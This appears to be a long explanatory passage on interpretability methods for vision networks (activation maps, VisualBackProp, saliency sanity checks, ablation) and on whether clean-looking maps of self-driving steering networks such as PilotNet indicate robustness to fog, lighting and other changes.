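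An optimiser makes a synthesised image by starting with random pixels, computing how each one affects the chosen unit, changing them slightly in the direction that raises the unit's response, and repeating. For the edge filter, every step darkens the left column and brightens the right one. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the left column ends up black and the right column white, which gives a sum of 3 and an activation of 2.5. The middle column keeps its random starting values because its weight is 0. This image shows nothing that the picture of the weights doesn't already show, so synthesised images are useful mainly in deeper layers.

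In deeper layers, this procedure tends to produce extreme pixel values and fine patterns that don't resemble any photograph. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues counteracted this in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) by shrinking the pixel values, blurring the image, and blanking out pixels that were faint or contributed little. Their images are much easier to recognise, partly because these constraints favour smooth, simple shapes.

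Another way to study a unit is to search a data set for the images that activate it most, but this can also mislead. In the network Yosinski and colleagues examined, the nine images that most activated one fifth-layer channel all showed dogs' faces, but the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. The synthesised images partly revealed this response.

### Making an activation map

An engineer makes an activation map in seven steps:

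1. Choose an input image.
2. Run the trained network on it without changing any weights.
3. Choose a layer and read out its feature maps.
4. Choose one channel, or combine several by taking the average or the highest value at each position.
5. Rescale the numbers to the range of a display, usually 0 to 255.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the input image.
7. Assign colours, and often lay the result over the input image.

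Most of these steps involve a choice that can hide the effect of weather. Rescaling is the clearest case. Suppose the fog is lighter than in the earlier example, so that 60 per cent of the scene's light gets through (t = 0.6). The edge filter's sum falls from 1.2 to 0.72, and its activation falls from 0.70 to 0.22. If the engineer scales each map to its own maximum, the edge is the brightest point in both pictures:

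| | Clear air | Fog, t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the edge | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Brightness when each map has its own scale | 255 | 255 |
| Brightness when both maps share a scale | 255 | 80 |

The two pictures look equally good on separate scales, although the next layer receives less than a third of the signal. Separate scales can also make a harmless map look bad. If camera noise on a blank wall produces a maximum activation of 0.02, scaling to the maximum turns that noise into bright speckle.

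A shared scale avoids both errors but can make a weak signal look like no signal. On a linear scale from 0 to 1, an activation of 0.01 has a brightness of about 3 out of 255, which looks black, though the next layer might still use it. A logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1 would raise that brightness to 85, but it would also make large drops in activation look small.

The map also depends on whether the engineer reads the values before or after the ReLU. In the denser fog of the earlier example, the response was −0.02 at the edge and −0.5 on a blank wall. A map made before the ReLU shows this difference, but one made after it shows 0 in both places, which is what the next layer receives.

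Combining channels can hide a loss even on a shared scale. A second filter that averages the nine pixels, with no bias, outputs 0.60 on the clear edge and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.72 in the lighter fog, with an airlight of 0.9 as before. A map of the highest value across the two channels at each position therefore shows 0.70 in clear air and 0.72 in fog, so the edge seems slightly stronger even though the edge filter has lost two-thirds of its output. The average of the two channels falls from 0.65 to 0.47, which understates the loss.

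Showing every channel avoids this problem. The software that Yosinski and colleagues released does this, displaying the fifth layer of their network as 256 small grey pictures of 13×13 activations each. Printed papers usually have room for only a few channels. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares three versions of a network that labels road scenes, and shows three of the 32 channels in one early layer, chosen partly because they were the most similar across the versions. This makes the versions easy to compare, but leaves out the channels in which they differed most.

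The same comparison shows that cleaner maps are not always more useful. The version with 25 input channels and an extra normalisation step had noisier maps, with defective edges on curved road lines and zebra crossings, but it responded more evenly to vegetation in sun and shade and separated vegetation better from other classes in the early layers.

Enlarging an activation map to the size of the input image can make it look more precise than it is. In NVIDIA's steering network, neighbouring positions in the fifth layer are 8 pixels apart in the input image, so each activation becomes a block of 8×8 pixels. But the activation depends on 61×61 pixels, an area 58 times as large, and its cause may lie anywhere in that area. This mismatch is much smaller in early layers.

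When the map is laid over the photograph, a viewer may also credit the network with detecting road edges that are visible only in the photograph.

The choice of input image limits what can be concluded from a map, since a map of a sunny road contains no information about fog. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) goes further than most by showing saliency maps of driving networks in summer and winter, each without noise and with two strengths of added noise, so readers can see what changes with the conditions.

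### A redesign prompted by pictures

Zeiler and Fergus gave engineers a strong reason to look at early layers. They inspected pictures of the first two layers of the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

Zeiler and Fergus needed another method for the second layer, because its weights cannot be shown as a colour image. They chose one activation, set all others in the layer to zero, and ran the layers below in reverse, using the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally. The result resembles a small piece of the photograph in which the parts that activated the unit stand out. They made such pictures for the nine strongest activations of a feature map. For one map in the fifth layer of their own network, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the pictures showed that the map responded to grass in the background, a feature that a classifier would need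 to recognise cows by their pasture.

The pictures of the 2012 network revealed two faults. The first-layer filters responded to very coarse or very fine patterns, with little in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when a layer samples the image too sparsely. The first layer's filters were 11×11 pixels and moved 4 pixels at a time. If an image has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, each step lands on a different part of the stripe pattern, and the filter's output repeats only every 20 pixels. The next layer then receives broad stripes that are not in the image.

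Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7×7 and the stride to 2. The new pictures had no visible aliasing. The network's top-5 error on the validation images fell from 18.1 to 16.5 per cent, and its top-1 error fell from 40.5 to 38.4 per cent.

This is good evidence that pictures of early layers can help engineers find design faults. Zeiler and Fergus made the change because of what they saw in the pictures, and the error on 50,000 validation images fell. Some of the gain may have come from replacing the partial connections in layers three to five with full ones, which they also did. The validation images came from the same collection as the training images, so the result shows better in-distribution performance but is little evidence of robustness to weather or new places.

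### Activation maps of driving networks

Researchers soon made similar pictures for driving. In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) trained a network on 12 hours of driving in a video game to estimate 13 quantities, such as the car's angle to the road and its distance to the lane markings. A simple controller then used these estimates to steer. They trained a second network on real street images to estimate the distance to nearby cars.

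Chen and colleagues made what they call a response map by taking the highest value among all filters at each position in the fourth layer. The game network responded strongly at lane markings, and the street network at nearby cars. This difference fits the two tasks, since most of the street images had no lane markings. But as the brightness example showed, a map of highest values doesn't identify which filter responded. The map therefore shows that something in the layer reacts to a car, but not that the reaction measures distance.

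NVIDIA's 2016 steering network is a more direct example, because Bojarski and colleagues published maps of its first two layers. The network splits each camera image into one channel for brightness and two for colour, normalises it with fixed values, and then passes it through five convolutional layers. It outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius, because r would be infinite on a straight road, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero.

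The roughly 72 hours of recorded driving came mostly from central New Jersey, with highway driving from four other states. The recordings covered clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather, both day and night, and included tunnels, residential streets and unpaved roads. Bojarski and colleagues trained the network only on frames where the driver was staying in a lane.

In road tests, the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time on a typical drive near the researchers' New Jersey office, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. It also drove 10 miles on a divided highway without any intervention. Most of the training data came from the same area as these tests.

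The paper shows the first two layers' activation maps for two images. On an unpaved road, the maps clearly show the outline of the road. In a forest with no road, they contain mostly noise, which Bojarski and colleagues interpreted as a sign that the network found no useful information in the image. Because nobody had trained the network to detect the outlines of roads, they concluded that it had learned to detect useful road features with only the human steering angle as a training signal.

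"End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars" does not report how the brightness of the maps was scaled. If each map had its own scale, the noise in the forest maps may have been very weak or as strong as the road's outline. The paper does not present the pictures as evidence of robustness, and it ends by calling for more work to improve the network's robustness, to find ways to verify it, and to improve the pictures of its internal processing. Two images would be weak evidence of robustness anyway, and the training data included unpaved roads.

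### Salient objects

A layer with dozens of channels gives dozens of maps for every frame, too many to watch while a car is moving. Later in 2016, Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, in *VisualBackProp* (2016), presented a way to combine the maps of all convolutional layers into a single mask. The early maps are sharp but contain many irrelevant details, while the late ones contain fewer but are coarse. The researchers wanted the detail of the early maps only in places where the late ones also respond. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, applied the method to NVIDIA's steering network, by then called PilotNet, in six steps:

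1. Average the feature maps of each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the last layer's average map to the size of the map below it. Each value spreads over the positions that its filter covered.
3. Multiply the enlarged map, position by position, by the average map of the layer below. The result is an intermediate mask.
4. Enlarge this mask to the size of the next map down.
5. Multiply it by that layer's average map.
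6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the mask reaches the size of the input image, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

In an invented example, a lane line has an average activation of 0.8 in an early layer and 0.5 in a later one, while a tree has 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying the two values gives 0.40 for the lane line and 0.09 for the tree, so the lane line stands out despite its lower activation in the early layer.

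Multiplying the layers also makes the final rescaling more misleading than it is for a single map. If fog reduced every average map to a third of its clear-weather values, the product of the five layers would fall to 1/243 of what it was, but the mask would look the same after rescaling.

The method was designed partly for speed. On the same graphics processor, it averaged 2.0 milliseconds per image, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that gave similar pictures. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues also used the masks to examine errors. In one sharp turn, the mask marked poor visual cues, and the network's steering-wheel angle was off by 20.7 degrees in the worse of two examples. They noted that the quality of such pictures is hard to measure and that no standard measure existed.

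The mask is computed only from the activations of the convolutional layers, so replacing the three fully connected layers that compute the steering would not change the mask for any image. Both papers nevertheless present it as showing the image regions that contribute most to the output, which would make it a heat map. The 2016 paper proves that a pixel's value in the mask is proportional to the pixel's brightness times a sum, over all paths from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, of the product of the activations along each path. A pixel's actual contribution also depends on the weights along those paths. The researchers argue that the difference is small when the filters are small, but the mask does not show whether the steering layers use a strong activation or ignore it.

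The 2017 paper therefore includes a test with the steering output. The researchers marked all pixels where the mask exceeded a threshold and enlarged the marked regions by 30 pixels, because an activation in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image. They then shifted only the marked pixels, only the remaining pixels, or the whole image sideways, and measured the median change in the predicted 1/r over 200 images. Shifting the marked pixels changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the remaining pixels had a much smaller effect.

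The test shows that the marked regions contain most of what determined the steering in those images. It is weaker evidence that the mask found the right objects within those regions, because the margin is so wide. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the input size of early PilotNet versions as 209 by 65 pixels. If the margin applied to images of that size, it would expand a thin mark halfway up the image into a strip covering nearly the full height. A cruder method that marked most of the road might have passed the same test.

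The masks looked sensible. They highlighted lane lines, the lower edges of cars, parked cars on a street without markings, and grass at the edge of a road, while largely ignoring the lines of a crosswalk. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the researchers believed the training data contained no such vehicle. By 2020 NVIDIA's test cars regularly displayed the mask, and the team listed it among its tools for finding hidden faults.

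Some later versions changed the formula. *Deep Steering* (2017) adds each layer's average map back in after the multiplication. In the example above, the lane line then scores 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20 and the tree 0.09 + 0.90 = 0.99. The ratio between them falls from more than 4 to about 1.2, so the picture shows much more of what the later layers had filtered out.

Maanpää and colleagues applied the original method to the network that combines camera and laser range sensor data, on winter and gravel roads in Finland. They scaled the masks logarithmically so that weak activations would be visible alongside strong ones. The camera masks highlighted lane lines, especially the right one, and other features that follow the road's curve. These features usually have high contrast, and the masks could also highlight high-contrast features unrelated to the curve. The laser masks were hard to interpret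 because the laser images are only 11 pixels high.

Current driving research continues the practice, mostly with other methods. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses EigenCAM, which displays the strongest pattern shared by a layer's feature maps without using the network's output. Its pictures show the new network responding to small, distant traffic lights. *FlowAD* (2026) compares Grad-CAM pictures with and without its new module. With the module, important vehicles are brighter and the background is darker. The paper concludes that the module makes the driving system more robust, although the pictures do not measure driving performance.

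### What carries over to vision transformers

Engineers can make some of the same pictures for vision transformers, which work on image patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the standard design. Its patches are typically 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224-pixel image yields a 14×14 grid of patches. The first layer is equivalent to a convolution whose patch-sized filters move 16 pixels at a time, so engineers can still make pictures of the filter weights.

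Activation maps can also be made for transformers, but they mean something different. Each patch has a list of activations, and taking the same entry from every patch gives a feature map, here only 14×14. In attention layers, each patch collects information from all the others in proportion to computed scores. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues found that some parts of the lowest layers already combine information from most of the image. A bright spot in an early layer of a transformer may therefore be caused by something on the other side of the picture, whereas in a convolutional network the cause is within a few pixels.

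In practice, each patch's activation mostly reflects its own part of the image. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues show a fifth-layer feature that seems to detect gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, it activates on almost all the gravel patches but not on the lizard. The last layer is an exception, because its maps are nearly uniform. Ghiasi and colleagues confirmed this by applying the final classifier, which normally uses a special summary token, to single patches instead. Accuracy still averaged 75.8 per cent, compared with 84.2 per cent normally, so each patch must contain information about the whole image by then. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) had reported that patches in standard transformers stay localised even in the higher layers, so researchers disagree about the last layer.

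Ghiasi and colleagues synthesised recognisable images for units in a vision transformer's feed-forward layers, which expand each patch's 768 activations to 3,072. The same procedure produced only fine, meaningless patterns for the queries, keys and values that attention uses. They suspect that each of the 768 activations encodes several concepts, and that the wider layers separate them.

Transformers also make the scaling problem worse. A common picture shows the overall size, or norm, of each patch's activations, and many transformers have a few patches with extremely large norms. Suppose most patches have norms between 20 and 50 and one has 500. If brightness is scaled to the largest norm, the ordinary patches appear at 4 to 10 per cent of full brightness, and the picture is a bright dot on a nearly black background. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis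 and colleagues, 2026) found such outliers in small transformers as well as large ones.

The outliers tend to lie in uniform areas of the image, and these bright patches are a poor guide to what the image shows there. In the largest model that Baxevanakis and colleagues examined, a simple classifier trained on the patches' activations identified the position of 45 per cent of ordinary patches but only 8 per cent of outliers. Classification of the whole image was 68 per cent accurate from outliers and 50 per cent from ordinary patches, so the network seems to use outliers to store information about the whole image. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) instead concludes that the outliers carry the texture and structure of the background.

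Adding a few extra tokens that belong to no patch, called registers, removes the outliers from the picture. Registers also raised accuracy slightly in the models that Baxevanakis and colleagues compared, from 86.9 to 87.3 per cent in the largest. They normally require retraining the network, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the outliers to particular neurons and removed the outliers by editing those neurons' activations. If only a readable picture is needed, capping the brightness scale below the outliers makes the ordinary patches visible again, but the outliers then look like any other bright patch.

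## Does a good-looking activation map show that a network is robust?

When the first layers of a steering network respond strongly along the borders of a road, it is tempting to conclude that the network will also steer well in fog or in another town. Written out, the inference has four premises:

1. The activation maps show road edges.
2. They show road edges because of what the network learned.
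3. The network's output depends on what the maps show.
4. The images inspected represent the conditions of use.

Bojarski and colleagues argued only for the first two premises when they published their activation maps of an unpaved road. An engineer who concludes from such maps that the network will cope with new conditions needs all four.

### Choosing the image and the channel

A channel that traces the road is easy to find. NVIDIA's design has 24 channels in its first layer. Suppose that each had a one in ten chance of tracing the road in a given photograph, independently of the others. The chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9²⁴, or 92 per cent. An engineer who displays the best channel would therefore nearly always have a good picture, and choosing the photograph as well would make one even more likely.

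In *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning*, Samak, Samak and Kandhasamy (2020) avoided part of this problem. They trained three small steering networks in a simulator, drew a sample image for each at random, and displayed maps from all three convolutional layers. But they still judged the maps by eye, and a viewer who expects road edges may see edges in a vague pattern.

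A measurement can replace the viewer's judgement. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) uses a score called intersection over union, which is the area where a channel is active and the labelled object is present, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. If a road edge covers 400 pixels, the strong activations cover 600, and they overlap on 300, the score is 300/(400 + 600 − 300) = 0.43. An engineer can compute this for every channel over hundreds of images. For many driving networks, the first premise probably passes this check.

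### Edges without training

Early layers can produce pictures of edges without having learned anything. Take a filter with arbitrary weights and no bias:

```
 0.3  -0.8   0.5
-0.6   0.2   0.9
 0.4  -0.1  -0.7
```

The filter's three columns add up to 0.1, −0.7 and 0.7, for a total of 0.1. When the filter passes over a lane line of brightness 0.8 on asphalt of brightness 0.4, its output is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 on plain asphalt and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 on the paint. At the left border of the line, where two columns lie on asphalt and one on paint, the output is 0.04 − 0.28 + 0.56 = 0.32. The border is therefore eight times as bright as the asphalt in the activation map, even though the filter is untrained. Almost any filter would do something similar, because its response changes wherever neighbouring pixels differ.

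In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in heat maps. In their first test, they replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the first layer, and compared the heat maps before and after. A heat map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps also closely resembled the output of a plain edge detector, which uses no network.

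In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks fitted more than 95 per cent of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Two further methods, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, still produced maps that clearly showed the shape of the handwritten digit in the image. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for valid explanations.

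They traced the edges to the convolution itself, using a network with a single filter whose output is the sum of its activations. The saliency of a pixel in this network is the sum of the weights that active units apply to it. With the arbitrary filter above, every unit over plain asphalt or paint is active, so the saliency there is 0.1. The units that straddle the right border of the lane line have a response of −0.20, which the ReLU sets to zero. Their weights drop out of the sums, and the saliency of the three nearest columns of pixels becomes 0, 0.8 and −0.6. The saliency map therefore marks the border of the lane line even though the network is untrained.

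Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, so the objection may apply only to some methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the randomisation test again and found that its maps differed greatly after randomisation. But passing is only a minimum requirement. It shows that the map depends on the weights, which can also be true for a network that learned a shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test raw activation maps or VisualBackProp, the method behind NVIDIA's masks. Engineers can easily run the check by passing one photograph through both the trained network and a copy with random weights, then displaying the two maps on a shared scale. NVIDIA's forest image cannot replace this check. It shows that the maps don't trace a road in every picture, but an edge detector would also trace a road's outline and produce clutter among trees.

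Training improves the early layers. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) found in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks with random lower layers performed worse than networks with learned ones. But the first layer is much the same for almost any task. Networks trained on photographs tend to learn filters for edges, stripes and patches of colour, whether or not the photographs have labels.

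To measure how general each layer is, Yosinski and colleagues split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the classes. With one or two copied layers, accuracy nearly matched the 62.5 per cent reached by a network trained entirely on that half. It fell slightly with three copied layers and further with four to seven. Part of the fall came from separating layers that had adapted to each other, because accuracy also fell when they copied middle layers from a network trained on the same half.

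The original network and the one built on its first two layers produce identical activation maps in those layers for every image, but they sort images into different classes. Networks that differ in robustness can also share their early layers. The classifiers in the earlier example of trees along the bends could all get their two cues from the same early layers. Their early maps would then be identical, but their accuracy in the town with reversed trees would range from 84.1 to 9.0 per cent, depending on how much weight the later layers gave to the trees.

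Networks with similar-looking first layers can differ in robustness. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) replaces early layers with filters that must follow the Gabor function, a formula for striped patterns. In pictures from AlexNet, an early image classifier, the ordinary and replacement filters look alike, with blobs, edges and bars of various sizes. The paper found that networks with the replacement layers were more robust to adversarial changes.

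### Bright regions that do not affect the steering

Even a learned response to the road affects a network's output only if later layers use it. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested this on a steering network with a built-in heat map. Five convolutional layers turn each frame into a grid of 10 × 20 positions with 64 activations each. An attention module gives each position a weight, with the 200 weights adding up to 1, and the network multiplies the activations by these weights before it computes the steering. A bright region in this map therefore passes more signal to the steering layers, which is not guaranteed for an ordinary activation map.

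The researchers scattered 500 random points over the camera frame, with more where the weights were high, and grouped nearby points into blobs. They then blacked out one blob at a time in the frame and measured how much worse the predicted steering became. In recordings published by Comma.ai, 62 per cent of the blobs had no causal effect on the steering, compared with 58 per cent in a second set from Californian highways.

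Kim and Canny call these blobs spurious, meaning only that they did not affect the output. They attribute the blobs to attention having to let through everything that might matter. Trees and bushes often stand where road signs do, so the attention module passes them on, and later layers discard them if they contain no sign. A bright region can therefore be one that the network processed but did not use.

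Blacking out regions is an imperfect test. If both lane lines guide the steering, removing one may change nothing because the other is still visible, so some of the "spurious" blobs may be redundant rather than irrelevant. A black patch is also an unusual input, which could disturb the steering even where the original content had no influence. But the experiment shows that a bright region needs a separate test before anyone treats it as a cause of the steering, and about four in ten blobs passed that test.

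Networks with clearly different maps also steered about equally well. A penalty during training made the network spread its attention more widely. On the Comma.ai test recordings, the average steering error was 2.52 degrees without the penalty, and 2.56 and 2.44 degrees at two penalty strengths. A network with the same convolutional layers but no attention module had an error of 2.54 degrees.

### What ablation measures

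Another way to test whether a channel matters is ablation, which means switching the channel off and measuring the effect on the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to ask whether the channels that are easiest to interpret are also the most important. For each channel they computed its class selectivity:

```
selectivity = (highest class average − average over other classes)
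              / (highest class average + average over other classes)
```

A channel with an average activation of 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, while a channel that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0.

A channel's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, removing a highly selective channel did no more harm than removing an unselective one. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, selective channels were less important on average (rank correlation −0.43), mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or synthesising images for them, may mislead researchers about how a network works.

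This result applies only indirectly to road edges. An edge filter responds to edges in images of every class, so its class selectivity is low even if its activation map is very clear. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features such as edges.

Zhou and colleagues replied that average accuracy over all classes hides the damage to individual classes. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they switched off a channel that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels. For more than half of the channels in the fifth layer, switching off the channel reduced accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. A channel's selectivity predicted its largest drop on any class reasonably well.

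Both results can be true. If unpaved roads make up a small share of the test, switching off one channel might make the network fail on them while barely changing the average steering error. Engineers should therefore measure the effect of ablation separately for each kind of road and weather.

Ablating one channel at a time can also underestimate a channel's importance when another channel duplicates it. If two channels detect the same lane line and the next layer uses the stronger response, the network loses the line only if both are removed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites such redundancy as one reason single-unit ablations can mislead, and suggests that this may explain the conflicting results. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment that avoids the problem by penalising selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective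 units, and in some cases learning them made performance worse.

Morcos and colleagues also found a measure based on ablation that does track performance: how quickly accuracy falls as more and more randomly chosen channels are switched off. Among 192 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, those whose accuracy fell more slowly did better on test images, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The test images came from the training distribution, and the researchers left open whether the relation holds under a distribution shift.

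### Detecting an obstacle and driving into it

The Fail2Drive crash mentioned earlier also counts against the third premise. TransFuser++ drove at full speed into a vehicle it had explicitly marked, and such a mark is a clearer sign of detection than a bright area in an early layer.

PlanT 2.0, which reads object data from the simulator, scored perfectly on the benchmark's combined measure in a familiar roadworks scene. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones, leaving only the large warning sign that blocked the lane, the score fell to 0. They conclude that the model had learned to steer around the cones rather than around whatever occupies the lane. So even a flawless picture of the scene inside the network would not have been enough to predict that it would avoid the obstacle.

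The third premise is also too weak. An output can depend on both road edges and other cues. The earlier bend classifier, for example, uses the lane lines but is still wrong on 91 per cent of bends when the trees reverse. To support the conclusion, the premise would have to be that the output depends on road edges and on little else that could change. NVIDIA's pixel-shift test provides some evidence of this, but only for 200 images.

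### Three networks with sensible maps

Samak and colleagues published both activation maps and robustness tests for the same driving networks, which makes their paper the closest thing to a direct test of the inference. Their networks were small, with 14,065 learned weights, three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Each learned to steer from recordings of manual driving in its own simulated environment:

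- The smooth-driving network learned from 10 laps of a race track with a few sharp turns and a bridge.
- The mountain network learned from 20 laps of a winding, bumpy road with blind turns and many shadows.
- The obstacle network learned from 20 laps of the race track with traffic cones that blocked about half the road at a time.

Before any driving test, Samak and colleagues inspected the activation maps to confirm that the networks had learned to detect relevant features. The smooth-driving network responded mainly to road boundaries and moderately to lane markings. The mountain network clearly detected solid lane markings and responded weakly to dashed ones. The obstacle network responded very strongly to cones and weakly to lane markings. In all three, strong activations marked areas where the car should not drive, or the borders of those areas.

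They then let the networks drive in the conditions of training and scored their autonomy, the share of the lap time without human help, with each intervention counted as six seconds. All three reached about 100 per cent. Next, they changed the brightness of the simulated light in steps of 0.1 candela and its direction in steps of one degree, and noted the range over which each network kept an autonomy of about 100 per cent:

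| | Smooth driving | Mountain road | Obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in light intensity (candela) | −0.4 to +0.1 | −0.2 to +0.9 | −0.6 to +1.0 |
| Change in light direction (degrees) | −14 to +1 | −2 to +4 | −18 to +28 |
| Change in starting angle of the car (degrees) | −35 to +15 | −25 to +25 | −55 to +40 |
| Autonomy in the opposite direction (per cent) | 96.9 | 72.9 | 91.1 |

The obstacle network tolerated a 46-degree range of light directions, and the mountain network a 6-degree range. The smooth-driving network tolerated only a small increase in brightness, while the mountain network tolerated one nine times as large. But the smooth-driving network handled changes in light direction better than the mountain network, so no single ranking of the three by robustness would have predicted both results.

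Samak and colleagues attribute the differences to the driving each network learned. The obstacle network had practised sharp evasive manoeuvres on an easy course, which helped it recover when a change of light caused an error. The smooth-driving network had learned gentle steering and could not handle sharp turns after a disturbance. The mountain network sometimes left its road because the road was difficult. If this is right, much of the difference arose in the later layers and the training examples, so early activation maps could not have shown it.

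The comparison has a serious weakness because the networks did not all drive on the same track. A small steering error that is harmless on a wide race track may take the car off a mountain road, so the mountain network's narrow range of light directions could be due to the road rather than the network. The smooth-driving and obstacle networks shared the race track, but only the obstacle network had to avoid cones. The two also differed in how much training data they had and how many cameras recorded it.

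A second experiment in the same paper removes most of these differences. Samak and colleagues trained NVIDIA's steering network twice for smooth driving on the race track, once with NVIDIA's training procedure and once with their own. Both versions reached about 100 per cent autonomy in the training conditions. The version trained with NVIDIA's procedure tolerated changes of −0.2 to +0.3 candela in light intensity and −3 to +7 degrees in light direction, while the version trained with Samak and colleagues' procedure tolerated −0.6 to +1.2 candela and −30 to +30 degrees.

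The new procedure changed the brightness of about 40 per cent of the training images and added artificial shadows to about 30 per cent, so the altered light was closer to the network's training distribution. The paper has no activation maps for these two versions, and it seems to test one trained network of each kind, so some of the difference may be random. Still, the gap is large, and the track and the network design were the same.

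### Why a training image cannot reveal the difference

The activation maps used sample images from the training data, which Samak and colleagues had recorded in constant light, so the maps contained little information about changes in light. Suppose two networks contain the edge filter from the earlier examples, one with a bias of −0.5 and the other −0.1. On the clear edge, where the sum is 1.2, their activations are 0.7 and 1.1. If each map has its own scale, both show the same white edge on a black background.

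In the dense fog of the earlier example, the first network's activation falls to 0 and the second's to 0.38. When visibility is 100 m, the second network can detect the lane line out to about 83 m, and the first only to about 29 m. In the clear image, only a faint edge, with a sum between 0.1 and 0.5, could have revealed this difference.

A sensible map on a training image is also weak evidence because robust and fragile networks both tend to have one. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of the networks that tolerate a change of light have sensible maps, and so do 90 per cent of those that don't. An engineer who starts with a 50 per cent probability of robustness should raise it to 51 per cent after seeing a sensible map, or lower it to 33 per cent after seeing a poor one.

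### An agent that followed a false lane

A supporter of the inference could answer that these networks might have used cues that the maps didn't show. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) describes an agent whose design rules this out. The agent has only 3,667 learned weights and drives a simulated car around a track seen from above. A self-attention module divides each 96 × 96 pixel frame into 529 overlapping patches, scores them, and selects the ten with the highest scores. The controller receives only the positions of these ten patches, so marking them on the frame shows which parts of the image the steering depends on.

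The marked patches looked right. Most lay along the borders of the road, and before a turn they moved to the turn. The agent averaged 914 points over 100 test drives, where 900 counts as solving the task. It also coped with changes it had not met in training:

| Condition | Selected patches only | World model | Standard reinforcement learning (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original track | 914 | 901 | 865 |
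| Changed colours of road and grass | 866 | 655 | 505 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 166 | 615 |
| Red blob in the background | 898 | 446 | 855 |

The world-model agent first learns to compress and reconstruct whole frames, including details that don't matter for driving. These results support a moderate version of the inference from a good-looking activation map to robustness. An agent that can use only a few patches on the road is unaffected by many changes elsewhere in the frame.

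Tang and colleagues added a false lane beside the real one. The selected patches moved to the false lane, and the car crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with online videos, the agent failed, and in one frame the patches had clustered on a cat with a white belly. The agent scored −58 on a background of random noise.

The agent meets the first three premises about as well as any network could, since its patches marked the road, training had produced this behaviour, and the steering depended on nothing else. It failed because the new images contained something else that resembled a road border. A map from the original track shows that the agent selects road borders there, but not which other patterns it would select. The researchers note that attention-based methods had an advantage under their milder changes, which left the road's own features looking largely the same.

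### Does a noisy map mean failure?

The forest example from Bojarski and colleagues does not show that a noisy activation map means a network is failing, though that inference seems safer than inferring robustness from a good-looking map. They came close to making it when they took the noisy maps as a sign that the network found nothing useful in the forest image. The image contains no road, so there is no correct steering angle and no failure to explain.

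The maps also came from the first two layers, where a unit depends on only 5×5 or 13×13 pixels of the input. Such a unit can respond to the edge of a leaf or a branch, but it cannot detect that a road is missing. A forest contains thousands of these small edges, scattered in all directions, so the apparent noise in the maps may be an accurate record of them.

Other maps look wrong even though the system partly works. When Tang and colleagues trained their agent from scratch on a track surrounded by random noise, it selected only patches of noise and never the road. It still averaged 577 points with ten patches and 660 with twenty. These scores are far below the 900 needed to solve the task but far above the −58 of the agent trained on grass. The new agent apparently drove by avoiding the noise, so the positions of the noisy patches indicated where the road was.

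Gerstenecker and colleagues found a similar case with cars parked at unusual angles. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often marked these cars at the angle that is usual in the simulator, but in some of these cases they steered past safely despite the error in the picture.

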